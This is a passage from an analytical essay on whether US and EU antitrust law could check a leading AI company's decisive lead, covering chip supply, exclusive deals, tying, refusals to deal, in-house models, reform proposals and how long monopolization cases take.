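The lag might also grow. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the lab with the best internal models makes the fastest progress on the next ones. Followers would also use AI models to do research, but weaker ones. Korinek and Vipra add that the loop works only if further progress does not become harder too quickly.

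Training costs fall partly because techniques spread from one company to another. If the leader's own AI discovers the techniques and the leader keeps them private, costs fall mainly for the leader, and the assumption that training gets cheaper for everyone fails. The argument about user data would still hold, since an AI that improves itself needs customers' data even less, but that would no longer help the followers much.

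### If chips are scarce

Goldstein and Salib leave the markets for chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, though they concede that both look more concentrated than the market for models. Fast-following assumes that a follower with enough money can buy what it needs, which may not be true when chips are scarce. Narechania and Sitaraman note that Apple reportedly took all of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's capacity for what were then its most advanced chips. Firm B, which contracts for most of the chipmakers' upcoming supply, could similarly leave its AI rivals short of chips. A follower might then know how to build a competing model cheaply but be unable to train it, or to run it for more than a few customers.

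Open weights would not solve this problem. Anyone can download the model, but serving it to millions of people takes large numbers of chips, usually rented from one of the large cloud companies.

A chip shortage does not always favour the leader, however. Goldstein and Salib use the example of a factory that could supply all the world's ping-pong balls. A second factory would be wasteful unless demand outgrew the first one's capacity. If the leading AI company cannot get enough chips to serve everyone, the customers it turns away will buy from somebody else. The shortage helps the leader only if the leader holds most of the chips. High chip prices also attract new suppliers. Google, AMD and Intel are trying to take business from Nvidia, though new chip factories take years to build.

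### If the leader stops releasing its models

Trailing AI companies learn from what the leaders release. Vipra and Korinek cite Alpaca, an early open model trained on the outputs of a closed one. Published research also helps, but by 2023 the leading companies had become secretive, and OpenAI withheld even the size of GPT-4. Vipra and Korinek thought this secrecy would make it harder for competitors to adopt the leaders' methods.

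Firm A is the easiest of the three to catch up with, because it sells its best model to anyone who pays. Rivals can study the model's answers and may be able to use the model in their own research. Firm C gives rivals nothing to study, so they would have to find its methods independently or hire people who know them. They might not even know that Firm C was ahead.

Firm C can't earn money by selling a model it withholds, so it has to pay for the next training run in some other way, such as from sales of its older models or from investors. That could slow the firm down, unless its internal AI is valuable enough to make up for the lost sales.

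The measurements above would also not show Firm C's lead, because Raschka compares only models that the public can use. He notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The published gap could stay at three months while the real gap grew.

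## Why a monopoly won by a better product is lawful

Suppose Firm A's model stays far better than its rivals' models, their customers leave, and within a few years Firm A has 90% of a well-defined market with high barriers to entry. A court would easily find that Firm A has monopoly power. The government would still lose a monopolization case, because it would have to show that Firm A did something wrong, and selling a better product does not count.

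The idea that a firm may lawfully win a monopoly with a better product is as old as the Sherman Act. *The Morality of Monopolization Law* (2022), a law review article, recounts how one senator asked about a dealer who gained a monopoly because his shorthorn cattle were the best. Senator Hoar, who helped draft the Act, answered that a man who "got the whole business because nobody could do it as well" was not a monopolist. Hoar reserved that word for people who made fair competition impossible, for instance by buying up everyone else in the trade.

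### Alcoa and Grinnell

The best-known statement of the rule comes from the 1945 Alcoa ruling, which also supplied the market-share benchmarks. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins". He did not think the Sherman Act condemned a producer for outlasting all the others through "superior skill, foresight and industry".

Hand nevertheless ruled against Alcoa. The company said it had never excluded anyone and had only kept up with demand for aluminium. Hand replied that nothing had forced it to keep "doubling and redoubling its capacity before others entered the field". Any newcomer would face an experienced organisation that had already built the plant to serve new customers, and Hand could think of no more effective way to exclude competitors.

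The two halves of the opinion are hard to reconcile, because good competitors usually build enough capacity to serve their customers, and Hand gave no clear way to tell foresight from exclusion. If courts still followed the second half, an AI company that built data centres well ahead of demand might be breaking the law.

The two-part test that courts now use requires monopoly power and its "willful acquisition or maintenance". It comes from a 1966 Supreme Court case against Grinnell, whose subsidiaries had 87% of the national market for burglar and fire alarms monitored from a central station. Grinnell lost because it had bought competitors and signed restrictive agreements with others, so the Court did not have to decide whether a firm that won its monopoly with better alarms would have broken the law. Later courts have still treated the exception for a superior product, business acumen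 or historic accident as part of the definition.

"Historic accident" means that a monopoly can be lawful even if the firm did nothing to earn it. A lab that stumbled on a decisive training method would be as safe as one that spent ten years looking for it. But the word "maintenance" means that a firm can gain a monopoly lawfully and later break the law by how it keeps that monopoly.

### Prices, secrets and capacity

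Once a firm has a lawful monopoly, it may charge what it likes. In *Trinko*, a 2004 case about a telephone company's refusal to help its rivals, the Supreme Court called monopoly prices "an important element of the free-market system". The prospect of charging them attracts talent and leads firms to take the risks that produce new products. The Court added that firms need the opportunity to charge such prices "at least for a short period", a qualification that matters a great deal for AI.

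A monopolist may also keep its inventions to itself. In 1972 Kodak, which dominated film sales in the United States, launched a pocket camera with a new film. Berkey Photo, which sold cameras and developed film, complained that Kodak should have told competitors about the new format in advance so they could have products ready. A jury agreed, but an appeals court rejected the claim in 1979. It held that even a monopolist may normally release its products when and how it chooses, and that the first firm to design a new format is entitled to the lead time it gains. An AI company could rely on the same reasoning if rivals demanded early access to its next model or an explanation of how it worked.

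The *Berkey Photo* court also weakened Hand's argument about capacity by saying that a lawful monopolist may build a large and efficient factory to take advantage of its scale. A year later the FTC dismissed a complaint against du Pont, which had found a cheaper way to make a white pigment and was building enough capacity to capture most of the growth in demand. No court has formally overruled the second half of *Alcoa*, but a plaintiff would be unwise to rest a case on it.

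### Google's appeal

Google is now using the rule to defend its search business. In 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally kept its monopoly by paying browser makers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the default search engine. Google argues in its October 2026 appeal brief that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Competition on the merits means winning customers through better products, lower costs or lower prices. Google says this principle "disposes of this case".

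Google's *Appellant-Cross-Appellee's Initial Principal Brief* (2026), filed in May, opens with Hand's line about the successful competitor and distinguishes between making customers a better offer and depriving them of the freedom to accept a better offer from someone else. Google says it did only the first. It already handled 80% of American searches in 2009, years before the effects that the government complains of. Microsoft offered Apple 100% of the advertising revenue if Apple made Bing the default in its browser, but Apple still expected to earn less because its users would go back to Google. Mozilla switched Firefox to Yahoo in 2014, found that people disliked it, and returned to Google. Mulholland (2026), in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, likewise argues on Google's behalf that people use Google "because they want to".

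The government does not dispute that a firm may win with a better product. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) argues that even having the best product at the best price would not entitle Google to use contracts to hamper its rivals. Google was paying more than $26 billion a year to be the default search engine. According to the department, the contracts closed roughly half the search market to rivals and deprived them of the user data they needed to improve.

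Much of the argument concerns the trial judge's statement that the "key question" was whether the contracts "reasonably appear capable of significantly contributing to maintaining Google's monopoly power". Google objects that a better product can also do that, so the test would prohibit what antitrust law is supposed to encourage. This is a fair criticism of the sentence taken alone. The government replies that the judge had already distinguished exclusionary conduct from growth through a superior product, and had found that the contracts blocked rivals from competing.

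According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, both sides asked for a hearing as soon as December 9. Whichever side wins, the case is unlikely to help anyone who wants to sue Firm A, because the whole dispute is about contracts of a kind that Firm A doesn't have.

### How Europe differs

The "special responsibility" of dominant firms in European law comes from a 1983 case about Michelin tyres, in which the EU's Court of Justice also said that a finding of dominance is not in itself a reproach. Under this responsibility, a dominant firm may keep improving its product but may not use some methods open to smaller firms, such as certain loyalty rebates.

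Firm A's prices would carry more legal risk. In 1978 the same court said that a dominant firm abuses its position if its price has "no reasonable relation to the economic value" of the product. The authority has to compare the price with the firm's costs and then show that the price is unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products. This is hard. In the 1978 case, which concerned Chiquita bananas, the court threw out the finding on prices because the Commission had not worked out the costs. Such cases remain rare. In 2021 the drug company Aspen settled one by agreeing to cut the prices of six cancer medicines by 73% on average.

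In the earlier example, an AI company charges $98 for a task that people do for $100 and that competing AI firms would do for $5. An American court could do nothing about the $98 price. A European authority could argue that it is unfair, but the company would reply that a task worth $100 to the customer has an economic value of about $100. It would also want to count years of research, including failed projects, among its costs.

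Even a complete victory for the authority might not reduce the lead. An order to charge $10 would help customers and take away profits that the company might have spent on its next model. But it would also bring the company many more customers and make it harder for any rival with costs above $10 to compete. The European rule was designed to protect buyers from exploitation, not to stop a firm from getting too far ahead.

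### Incentives when the prize is enormous

Under American law, competitors who agree to raise their prices commit a crime, but a single firm may lawfully charge the same prices. *The Morality of Monopolization Law* argues that the monopolist is the greater danger to buyers, since the members of a cartel might start competing again at any time. The article quotes the economist Carl Shapiro, who said of a firm that raises its price, "that's bad for consumers, well that's not illegal". Defenders of the rule therefore need reasons that go beyond what buyers pay today.

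Their main reason is the one in *Trinko*, that firms will not take risks unless they can keep what they win. This is plausible for ordinary products, but it only justifies a prize large enough to make the effort worthwhile. Suppose four companies have equal chances of winning the lead, and each must spend $10 billion to compete. Competing pays if the prize is worth more than

$10 billion / 0.25 = $40 billion.

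If a decisive lead were worth $1 trillion, the law could take away 90% of it and each company would still have an expected return of $25 billion on its $10 billion investment. The companies would probably spend less, and some research would not happen. But the incentive argument does not require that the winner keep everything, especially if part of the prize is power over a government.

The words "at least for a short period" also suggest that the justification depends on the monopoly being temporary. It is reasonable to accept a temporary monopoly in exchange for an invention, because buyers benefit from competition once others have copied it. If the monopoly is entrenched, buyers never get that benefit.

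But if the law penalized companies for pulling ahead in the market, a company about to do so could avoid the penalty by not selling its best model. Firm A would have a reason to become Firm C, which is harder to observe and gives rivals nothing to learn from. A limit on success would therefore have to cover models companies keep to themselves.

### The cost of mistakes

Defenders of the rule also point to the risk of court errors. Courts often cannot tell aggressive competition from exclusion, and if they punish the wrong firms, others will compete less hard. This is why Google asks for "clear rules". Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor and later a federal judge, argued in 1984 that wrongly tolerating a monopoly is the less lasting mistake, because high prices will attract new competitors and eventually correct it. When a court wrongly condemns a useful practice, the precedent stays and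 every other firm has to avoid the practice too.

A decisive lead that becomes entrenched reverses this argument, because it is by definition a monopoly that does not correct itself. The difficulty is that nobody can identify such a lead in advance. Let p be the chance that a given lead will become entrenched, H the harm if it does and nobody acts, and C the cost of suppressing a lead that would have faded anyway. Acting makes sense if

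p × H > (1 − p) × C.

If one lead in a hundred becomes entrenched, H has to be more than 99 times C to justify acting. That would almost never be true of an ordinary product, but it might be true of AI that could overpower a state, and then even a small probability would be enough. But p is mostly guesswork. Sixteen labs had overtaken GPT-4 by late 2024, which shows how easily an estimate of p could be wrong. A court that hears evidence about past conduct is not well placed to make this kind of judgement.

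### What a court could order

A court can order a firm to stop cheating, but a firm that has only made the best product has done nothing wrong for the court to stop. Ordering it to raise its prices or make a worse product would hurt its customers, and ordering it to charge less would require the judge to regulate its prices indefinitely. Breaking up the firm might destroy whatever made its product the best.

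After the Second World War, Alcoa faced new competition mainly because the government had built aluminium plants for military production and sold many of them to Reynolds and Kaiser. In 1950, the judge considering remedies declined to break up Alcoa's American business.

An AI monopoly is easier to remedy than an aluminium monopoly in one respect, because a trained model is a file that can be copied and a smelter is not. A court could order a company to license its model to competitors while letting the company keep it. The claim that no order could work is therefore weaker than it used to be. The competitors would still need enough chips to run the model and enough skilled people to develop it further. The court would have to repeat the order for every new model, and each order would give more firms access to a very powerful system. If the model were useful for attacking computer networks,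 for example, this could be worse than leaving it with one firm.

Each of these reasons is weaker for a decisive lead than for an ordinary monopoly, and the incentive argument weakens most. The problem with outlawing dangerous leads is mainly practical, because someone would have to decide early which leads are dangerous.

### Proposals for liability without fault

Several people have tried to write that alternative into law. In 1959 Carl Kaysen, an economist, and Donald Turner, a lawyer who later ran the Antitrust Division, proposed a statute against "unreasonable market power" that required no proof of bad conduct. A court would have presumed market power if one company had at least half the sales in a market for five years, or if four or fewer companies had 80%. Even Kaysen and Turner made an exception for power that came from superior products or extraordinary efficiency, so the statute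 might not have applied to Firm A.

A task force appointed by President Johnson went further in 1968. It wanted to restructure large industries in which four or fewer firms had at least 70% of sales, until no firm had more than 12%.

The most ambitious attempt came from Senator Philip Hart of Michigan, whose Industrial Reorganization Act reached the Senate as S. 1167 in 1973. Under Hart's bill, a court would have presumed monopoly power if any of the following held:

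- A company earned more than 15% on its net worth after tax for five years in a row.
- Two or more companies in an industry had not substantially competed on price for three years in a row.
- Four or fewer companies made at least half the sales in a market in any one of the past three years.

A company could have defended itself by showing that its power came only from valid patents, or that breaking it up would sacrifice substantial economies of scale. Having a better product would not have been a defence. A new commission would have studied seven industries, including cars, steel, energy and computers, and brought cases before a special court.

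Hart's bill never became law. Congressional Research Service's *Monopoly and Monopolization* (2006) lists it among the unsuccessful attempts of the 1970s to create no-fault monopolization. Large companies opposed it, and its supporters were losing the argument among economists. The case for breaking up concentrated industries assumed that their high profits came from weak competition. In 1973 Harold Demsetz pointed out that if so, the small firms in those industries should have had high profits too, since they sold at the same prices. He found that it was mostly the large firms that had high profits, which suggested they had grown large because they were more efficient. Hart died in 1976, and in the following years imports gave American car and steel makers more competition than any court had. This probably made the proposals seem unnecessary as well as risky.

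Hart's thresholds would work badly for AI. A company that spends everything it earns on research, as the leading labs roughly do, would not meet the profit test. The market-share test would already be met, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together have about 84% of the chatbot market by Sensor Tower's count of users. The bill would have exposed today's AI companies to a break-up while they are still competing closely, and might not have covered Firm C. Kaysen and Turner's five-year test could apply too late, because a lead might become entrenched long before the five years were over. A better rule would have to measure capability directly, which none of these proposals tried to do.

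### Firm A under American law

Firm A does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because ordinary sales to its customers are not agreements in restraint of trade. It does not violate Section 2, because it did not get or keep its monopoly power through exclusionary conduct. Attempted monopolization also requires such conduct. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers acquisitions, and Firm A makes none.

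The FTC also has a vaguer power over unfair methods of competition, but the Congressional Research Service says that monopoly power alone does not count as a violation under that power either. *The Morality of Monopolization Law* argues that the FTC should use this power much more boldly, with new rules against exclusive contracts and below-cost pricing by dominant firms. But those rules would aim to push firms towards making better products, which Firm A already does.

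The size of the lead does not affect whether the monopoly is lawful. The antitrust statutes would allow Firm A, even with a two-year lead, to supply every police force and army in the country, charge each of them a monopoly price and refuse to explain how its model works. The sceptic's first premise therefore holds.

If Firm A started paying customers not to deal with its rivals, it would be in the same position as Google, even though it had won its monopoly fairly. Sustained selling below cost to drive out rivals could also be illegal in some circumstances. These limits are most useful against a firm whose lead is small enough to tempt it into such conduct. A firm whose model is far better than any other has little need for exclusive contracts, because its customers have no comparable alternative.

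## What a leading AI firm could do that would break the law

Firm A stays within antitrust law only because it relies on a better model and nothing else. Firm B also keeps chips from rivals, pays phone makers to carry only its assistant, and buys start-ups. Merger control covers the start-up purchases. The other two practices fall under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, so a court would have to decide whether each is *exclusionary conduct*, which keeps rivals out by means other than competition on the merits.

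### The Microsoft test

American courts usually answer that question with a test that a federal appeals court set out in 2001 in the government's case against Microsoft. Microsoft had a monopoly in personal computer operating systems and saw Netscape's web browser as a threat. If developers wrote programs that ran in the browser, people could use them on any computer and would no longer need Windows. Microsoft therefore tried to keep Netscape off new computers.

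The test has four steps:

1. The plaintiff must show that the conduct harmed the competitive process and so harmed consumers. Harm to one competitor is not enough, even if the monopolist acted out of malice.
2. The monopolist may offer a *procompetitive justification*, which is a genuine reason to regard the conduct as competition on the merits, such as lower costs or a more attractive product.
3. The plaintiff may rebut that justification.
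4. If the justification survives, the plaintiff must show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

The monopolist's intent matters only because it may help the court predict the effect.

Microsoft's licences forbade computer makers to remove the icon for its browser. Many makers would not install a second browser, because confused customers would phone their expensive support lines. Microsoft argued that its copyright in Windows allowed it to set such terms. The court called this argument nearly frivolous and said that owning a baseball bat does not excuse whatever the owner does with it. But the court let Microsoft forbid makers to launch a different interface automatically in place of the Windows desktop, because that would have drastically altered Microsoft's work and the ban did little harm to competition. Microsoft had also threatened Intel to make it stop helping with Java, a rival technology,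 and offered no justification that the court could weigh against the harm.

An AI company would often cite safety at the second step. In a September 2025 speech, *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, Slater, then head of the Antitrust Division, warned that monopolists may use privacy as a pretext for withholding data. They could use safety the same way. A court would find this pretext hard to detect, because a model that can break into computer networks really is dangerous to share.

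### Threats from young rivals

Microsoft also objected that nobody had proved Netscape or Java would have grown into real competition for Windows. The court replied that nobody could prove it, because Microsoft had interfered. It was enough that both products were plausible threats at the time and that shutting out young rivals can help preserve a monopoly. The court reasoned that a stricter rule would encourage monopolists to act against rivals earlier. It thought this concern especially important in industries with rapid technological change, and Slater quoted the passage in arguing that antitrust law can protect AI start-ups.

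So a plaintiff would not have to prove that a start-up with no revenue would have caught up with Firm B. But this looser standard of proof applies to liability, and the court wanted clearer proof of causation before a judge breaks up a company. Firm B would argue that its model is good enough to have won 90% of the market without the contracts, and it might be right. In that case, a judge could ban the contracts and leave Firm B's lead intact.

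### Exclusive supply of chips and computing power

Courts ask how much of the market a firm's exclusive contracts close to rivals. Under Section 1, the usual threshold is roughly 40% to 50%. The *Microsoft* court said a monopolist's exclusive contracts can violate Section 2 even if they close off less than that.

Only a very large buyer can demand exclusivity from chipmakers or cloud companies. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, considered such demands a minor risk for now, because most AI companies either lacked that buying power or belonged to groups with their own computing power. Firm B would be an exception.

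Suppose chipmakers will produce 10 million advanced chips next year and Firm B contracts for 6 million. If it uses them all to serve customers, it can say it is only meeting demand. If it needs 4 million and stores the rest, the surplus has no obvious purpose except to keep rivals short. According to Slawson, the government similarly accused Alcoa of buying more bauxite and water power than it needed. If Firm B simply outbids everyone, a plaintiff must prove, under a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, that the firm paid so much that it lost money and would probably recover the loss later. A clause forbidding the chipmakers to sell to rivals would be easier to challenge, because it adds nothing to Firm B's own supply.

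A supplier can also enforce exclusivity without putting it in a contract. Stucke and Ezrachi report in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that competition authorities were examining whether Nvidia punished customers who bought some of their products from other suppliers. When chips are scarce, a customer may fear that buying from another supplier will move it to the back of the queue.

### Exclusive distribution

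In August 2025 Elon Musk's X Corp and his AI company, xAI, sued Apple and OpenAI for building ChatGPT into the iPhone. They alleged that Apple had 65% of the American smartphone market and OpenAI had 80% of the chatbot market, according to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*. A federal judge let the case proceed that November without ruling on its merits, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* (2025).

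The plaintiffs dropped their claims against Apple in September 2026 and kept those against OpenAI. Apple and OpenAI say the arrangement was never exclusive (Constantin 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). A jury in Fort Worth will hear the remaining claims in March 2027, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网 2026, *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋*).

Harm to competition will be harder to show if the arrangement was not exclusive, although a default position has some value even when users can change it. Even an exclusive deal might shut out less competition than Microsoft's did in the 1990s, when installing a browser on new computers was one of only two cheap ways to reach users. ChatGPT, by contrast, won its first hundred million users through its website, without help from phone makers. Firm B's deals would do more damage if people came to use AI mainly through an assistant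 built into the phone that could access their messages and calendar when outside apps could not.

### Tying a model to other products

A firm *ties* two products when it sells one only to buyers who also take the other. Firm B might offer its best model only to businesses that rent its cloud servers. Stucke and Ezrachi give Google's Android as a precedent. Phone makers needed Google's app store to sell phones, and to get it they also had to install Google's search engine and browser. Stucke and Ezrachi call this a "Venus Flytrap" strategy because Google attracted phone makers and developers to an open system, then closed it once they depended on it.

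Courts treat some tying as illegal *per se*, without fully weighing its harms and benefits. The *Microsoft* court declined to apply that rule to software built into a platform, because combining products often improves them. Courts would probably also fully weigh the harms and benefits of building an AI assistant into an operating system.

Tying can protect a monopoly even when it earns the firm nothing extra today. Suppose a customer would pay $100 for Firm B's model and can buy office software anywhere for $10. If Firm B makes the customer take its own software for $30, the customer will pay only $80 for the model, and Firm B still collects $110 in total. But if the sellers of office software would have used their revenue to build competing models, the tie protects Firm B's monopoly. Many economists doubt that tying is a good way to extend a monopoly, based on arithmetic like this that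 leaves out the effect on rivals. Barnett likewise says that scholars accept the theory of monopoly leverage only in particular circumstances and otherwise see bundling as harmless or useful.

### Selling below cost

Antitrust law usually encourages low prices. Since 1993, the Supreme Court has required a plaintiff challenging them to prove that the firm priced below cost and was likely to recover its losses later. Lower courts generally count only costs that rise with output, so an AI company could lose billions on research and still be selling above cost in the legal sense.

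Suppose Firm B spends $100 a year to serve each of 100 million customers and charges them $60. It loses $4 billion a year, or $8 billion in two years. If its rivals then give up and it raises the price to $140, it needs another two years to recover the loss. If a follower can build a comparable model in six months, as Goldstein and Salib expect, Firm B never recovers the loss and the plaintiff loses. A plaintiff would have the best case against a firm whose lead is likely to last, but such a firm has the least need to cut its prices.

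### Attempted monopolization

A firm can be charged with attempted monopolization before it has a monopoly, because the charge requires only a "dangerous probability" that it will gain one. One federal appeals court suggested in 1992 that judges should presumptively reject such claims when the firm's share is below 30%, and usually reject them when it is between 30% and 50%. ChatGPT's share is 46.4% by Sensor Tower's count, which falls in the second range, but far above 50% by Graphite's count of sessions.

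Microsoft defeated the charge that it had tried to monopolize browsers, because the government had not explained which products competed with a browser or what would stop new ones from appearing. The court said the evidence that users were reluctant to switch showed only the kind of attachment people have to a brand of cereal. It also rejected as "far too speculative" a prediction of how Microsoft might come to control the web's technical standards. A plaintiff who argued that a firm with 35% of the market was about to automate AI research and leave its competitors behind would face the same objection, even if the forecast was sound.

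### Refusing to share

Most of the practices above involve contracts or prices. A leading firm might do more damage by refusing to deal with rivals, and American law seldom forbids that.

The main exception comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about skiing. One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years sold a joint ticket with Highlands, which owned the fourth. The company demanded a larger share of the proceeds and then cancelled the ticket. It refused even when Highlands in effect offered to buy its lift tickets at the retail price. The Court upheld a verdict for Highlands. A firm that refuses to sell to a rival at full price probably expects to gain more by weakening that rival.

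The Supreme Court also ruled in 1973 against Otter Tail, a power company that refused to supply or carry electricity for towns that wanted to run their own power systems. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the company had no engineering reason to refuse. A cloud company that refused to rent servers to a rival AI lab would be in a similar position.

The U.S. Supreme Court became much more cautious in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 statute required Verizon to share its telephone network with competitors, and Verizon had filled their orders badly. The Court found no antitrust violation and placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of Section 2. It reasoned that forced sharing discourages both the monopolist and its rivals from investing, requires judges to set prices and terms, and may help competitors collude. Verizon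 had never dealt with these rivals voluntarily, and it did not sell the services in question to the public.

Before *Trinko*, some lower courts had required the owner of an *essential facility*, one that rivals need and cannot duplicate, to give them access. The Supreme Court said in *Trinko* that it had "never recognized" this doctrine, but did not reject it. The doctrine would not help rivals much while several companies can each build a frontier model. If one firm had a decisive lead, their argument for access would be more convincing.

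*Trinko* also rested partly on regulators having already fined Verizon. The Court accepted that antitrust law is more useful where no regulator does the same job. No American agency makes AI companies share their models, so this part of the reasoning does not apply to them. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) criticises the decision more broadly for deferring to monopolists' choices about whom to deal with.

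Slawson describes how a court, at an earlier stage of the FTC's case against Facebook, turned these rulings into three conditions for an illegal refusal to deal. The monopolist must have dealt with the rival voluntarily before, it must still sell the product to similar customers, and its refusal must sacrifice short-term profit for no conceivable reason except to harm competition.

Slawson tests this on a company like Microsoft that dominates cloud computing and also has a stake in an AI lab. If the company cut off every other lab while its servers stood idle, it would probably lose an antitrust case. If it moved the computing power to its own model and the model became much better, it would win. The outcome is harder to call if its own model barely improves, because the company could still say it was trying to improve the model, and under the Facebook test that might be enough.

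European law is a little more demanding of dominant firms. Since 1998 the EU's Court of Justice has generally required a rival to show that access is indispensable and that a refusal would probably eliminate all competition from that rival. In 2025, in a case about an app that Google kept off Android Auto, the court relaxed this test for platforms that a dominant company built for others to use. The relaxed rule might cover a model that a company sells to outside developers, but it would not cover one built only for internal use.

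### Cutting off a customer who competes

In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf from its Claude models after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) call this a "kill switch" in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. Companies that sell models also sell products built on them, so they compete with their own customers. Those customers paid more than $37 billion for access to models in 2025, three times as much as in 2024.

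Windsurf could have met the first two conditions of the Facebook test, since it was already a customer and Anthropic kept selling to others. It would probably have failed the third, because not wanting to supply OpenAI is a conceivable business reason for refusing to sell to Windsurf. One of Anthropic's co-founders said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was joining a rival. Anthropic also had close competitors, so its monopoly power would have been hard to prove.

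If Firm B did the same, the answer on monopoly power would be different, but the business reason would still protect it. Giving competing customers slower service or charging them more would be at least as hard to challenge, because a firm that may refuse to sell can usually choose its terms. Article 102, by contrast, lists unequal conditions for equivalent transactions among its examples of abuse.

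### Keeping the best model in-house

Firm C's position is even stronger because it has never sold its best model, so a rival could not meet either of the first two conditions. Under *Trinko*, a firm does not have to share services that it does not offer to the public, and under *Berkey Photo*, even a monopolist may decide when to release a product. Firm C could use the model for years and refuse every offer. A charge of attempted monopolization would also fail, because it too requires exclusionary conduct.

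A company that has sold a model to rivals takes at least a small legal risk if it later cuts them off, but almost none if it never sells the model at all. A cautious lawyer therefore has a reason to recommend keeping the model secret.

### Proposals to compel access

To close this gap, Cotra proposes in an essay for Planned Obsolescence that AI companies be required to offer for sale any model they use internally, with a third party checking that they comply. No existing antitrust doctrine requires this, so it would need a new law.

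That law would have to address price, because Firm C could otherwise offer its model at $1 billion an hour. Requiring it to charge its own staff the same price would change nothing, since the money would stay inside the company. A court or agency would have to cap the price or reserve part of the computing power for outsiders. *Trinko* held that courts are badly suited to this kind of supervision, though a specialist agency might be able to do it.

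The rule would also force a company with a dangerous model either to sell it or to stop using it. That might be good if it deterred companies from secretly relying on systems too dangerous to release. But a company could not use a powerful hacking model to help repair important software before others had the same ability. The law would probably need an exception for such work, and companies would try to claim the exception for other uses.

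Ramzanali and Wheeler want Congress or the states to forbid unjust discrimination in the price, speed or quality of access to models. Providers could not cut off customers for competing with them or use customers' data to copy their products. Ramzanali and Wheeler compare these rules to the duties that lawmakers once placed on railways and telephone companies. The rules would help a company in Windsurf's position but would do little about Firm C, which does not discriminate among outsiders because it sells to none of them.

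Slawson would apply a similar idea to computing power through new laws that push suppliers to sell to any paying customer, and would nationalize the supply as a last resort. Slater prefers case-by-case enforcement and compares regulation to a sledgehammer and antitrust law to a scalpel.

### Whether the present market calls for action

Stucke and Ezrachi see opportunities for abuse at almost every stage of the AI supply chain. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about two thirds of the world market for rented cloud infrastructure in 2021, and AI developers later waited months for server time. Some developers took investment from these companies and spent it on the same companies' cloud services. Businesses that build on another company's model supply data that can improve it, and they find it harder to leave as the model adapts to them. Stucke and Ezrachi want early action because keeping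 a market open is far easier than reopening it.

Slater also worried that competitors could be shut out of key inputs, especially data, and distribution. In September 2025 a court ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, including AI companies. Slater presented the order as proof that antitrust law already helps keep AI markets competitive.

Barnett finds "little basis for antitrust intervention at this stage" and compares early action to the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. In Barnett's account, large technology companies supply money and computing power while developers supply expertise, and these partnerships help newcomers enter the market. Most developers deal with several large companies, so no single company can easily cut off their money and computing power.

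Some of Stucke and Ezrachi's own examples support Barnett. Anthropic took money from both Google and Amazon, and Microsoft worked with Meta as well as OpenAI. The close race among the leading labs also suggests that these relationships have not shut out competition so far. Barnett may therefore be right about the market of 2026, but his argument depends on developers having alternatives. If one model were far better than the rest, businesses that build on it could not easily split their purchases among several suppliers, and the leader could demand exclusivity when their contracts came up for renewal.

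### Several practices at once

A plaintiff suing Firm B would want the court to consider all its practices together. Suppose its chip contracts deprive rivals of 25% of the supply, its phone deals close off 20% of new users, and its deals with software platforms close off another 15%. Each practice might look tolerable alone, but together they could cripple a competitor.

The government similarly argued in *Microsoft* that a campaign of small acts can be illegal as a whole. The appeals court did not decide the point, because the trial judge had not identified a series of acts that each did slight harm but together did significant harm. A careful plaintiff would therefore build the case on Firm B's most clearly exclusionary contracts. The phone deals are probably the best choice, since Firm B is paying to keep rivals off the phones and cannot claim that it needed what it bought to serve its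 customers, as it can with chips.

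## How long monopolization cases take

A suit over Firm B's phone deals would closely resemble the government's case over Google Search, which also concerned payments for default placement. The government filed that case in October 2020. In early December 2026, an appeals court had still not ruled, and Google could still pay Apple to be the default search engine in Safari.

The largest monopolization cases since the 1960s bear out the sceptic's second premise, that enforcement takes years.

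| Case | Complaint | First ruling on liability | Remedy | End of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | January 1969 | None | None | None; the government dropped the case in January 1982 |
| AT&T | November 1974 | None; the parties settled in January 1982 | Breakup in January 1984 | February 1983 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | April 2000 | Breakup order in June 2000, which failed on appeal; conduct rules in November 2002 | June 2004 |
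| Google Search | October 2020 | August 2024 | September 2025; final judgment in December 2025 | Pending |
| Google ad tech | January 2023 | April 2025 | September 2026 | Pending |
| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025, for Meta | None | Pending |
| Amazon | September 2023 | None yet | None yet | – |
| Apple | March 2024 | None yet | None yet | – |
| Google Shopping (EU) | November 2010 | June 2017 | June 2017 | September 2024 |

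The European Commission investigates and decides such cases itself, so the time in the last row starts from the opening of its formal investigation. The American cases that reached a ruling took from just under two years (Microsoft) to almost five (Meta) to get there. The Amazon and Apple trials had not begun as of September 2026, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

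These cases are famous because they were large and the defendants fought hard, so they probably took longer than an ordinary case. But a case against a leading AI company would also be large, and the company could afford to fight it.

The IBM case went worst for the government, which had accused the company of monopolizing general-purpose computers. The trial opened in 1975 and had run for almost seven years, filling more than 100,000 pages of transcript, when the head of the Antitrust Division decided the case was without merit and dropped it. By then IBM was selling a personal computer, a kind of machine that did not exist when the case began. On the day the government dropped the IBM case in January 1982, AT&T settled its own case before the judge had ruled, agreeing to give up its local telephone companies, a breakup the Pentagon had opposed. AT&T is the only company in the table that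 has had to break itself up.

### The Google Search case

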